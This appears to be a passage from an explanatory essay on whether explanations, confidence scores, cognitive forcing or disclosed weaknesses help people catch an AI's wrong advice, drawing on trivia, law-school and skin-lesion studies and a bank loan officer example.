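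In one question, two systems had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake, and answered carbon with 93 percent confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87 percent confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check that the answer is element 7, nitrogen, whereas someone relying only on the confidence scores would have chosen carbon.

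Teams gave up wrong answers 12 percent more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make answers easier to check, but Gor and colleagues did not randomly assign explanations to questions, so the systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways. Players also tended to trust superficial features, such as the presence of quotations, that weren't the best predictors of a right answer.

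When one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5 percent of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this, apparently because they were more confident in their first answers. An experienced loan officer may similarly catch more of a model's mistakes but find it harder to notice a mistake that he and the model share.

### Alternatives to explanations

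If people accept advice because doing so takes no effort, one remedy is to make accepting it harder. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with "cognitive forcing", which includes asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice or making them wait for its explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

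The bank might accept this trade if bad loans cost it much more than lost customers, though it would also have to pay for the officers' extra time.

Asking people to answer first may also make them defend their answer. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, everyone answered before seeing the AI's choice. When the answers differed, the least confident people adopted the AI's answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the most confident. The example of the trivia teams suggests that confidence can keep people from correcting a mistake, though keeping their own answer would be sensible if confident people were usually right.

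Showing the model's confidence takes less of the user's time, but it helps users catch mistakes only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the law-school experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and students who saw its probabilities were no more accurate than those who saw only its answers. In the trivia tournament, when people and the model disagreed, using the model's confidence to decide between them worked little better than chance.

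A bank could instead tell people about the model's known weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 British adults who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a score for the assessment's reliability, and a heat map. Some also learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment.

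Learning about this weakness brought people's ratings of individual assessments closer to the model's actual performance, but it didn't reliably improve their trust in the system as a whole. Which lesions people saw had a much larger influence than what the researchers had told them. Ratings also didn't become more accurate with experience, which is unsurprising because nobody told the participants which assessments were right. The trivia teams did see how their AI teammates performed, and their rate of wrong answers fell from 28 to 18 percent over the rounds.

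Disclosing a model's weaknesses takes little effort, but the skin-lesion study measured ratings rather than decisions, so it can't show whether disclosure would help people catch more mistakes. General warnings could also make people reject good advice. If the officer learns only that the model "may be unreliable for some applicants", he may doubt its estimates for every applicant.

Information about a model's reliability seems more useful when it is more specific. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026), 272 people saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. People shown this information did not report understanding the system any better.

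The bank could do the same by giving its officer separate accuracy figures for salaried and self-employed borrowers. Reading them would take him a few seconds per file, but the bank would have to keep good records and decide which past cases count as similar.

Even a perfect record of how often the model was right in similar cases doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. If the model is right for 70 percent of self-employed applicants and the officer alone would be right for 60 percent, he would do worse by rejecting its advice on all of them. The officer can use the record to choose which files to examine more closely, but to catch a mistake he still needs something in the file that he can check.
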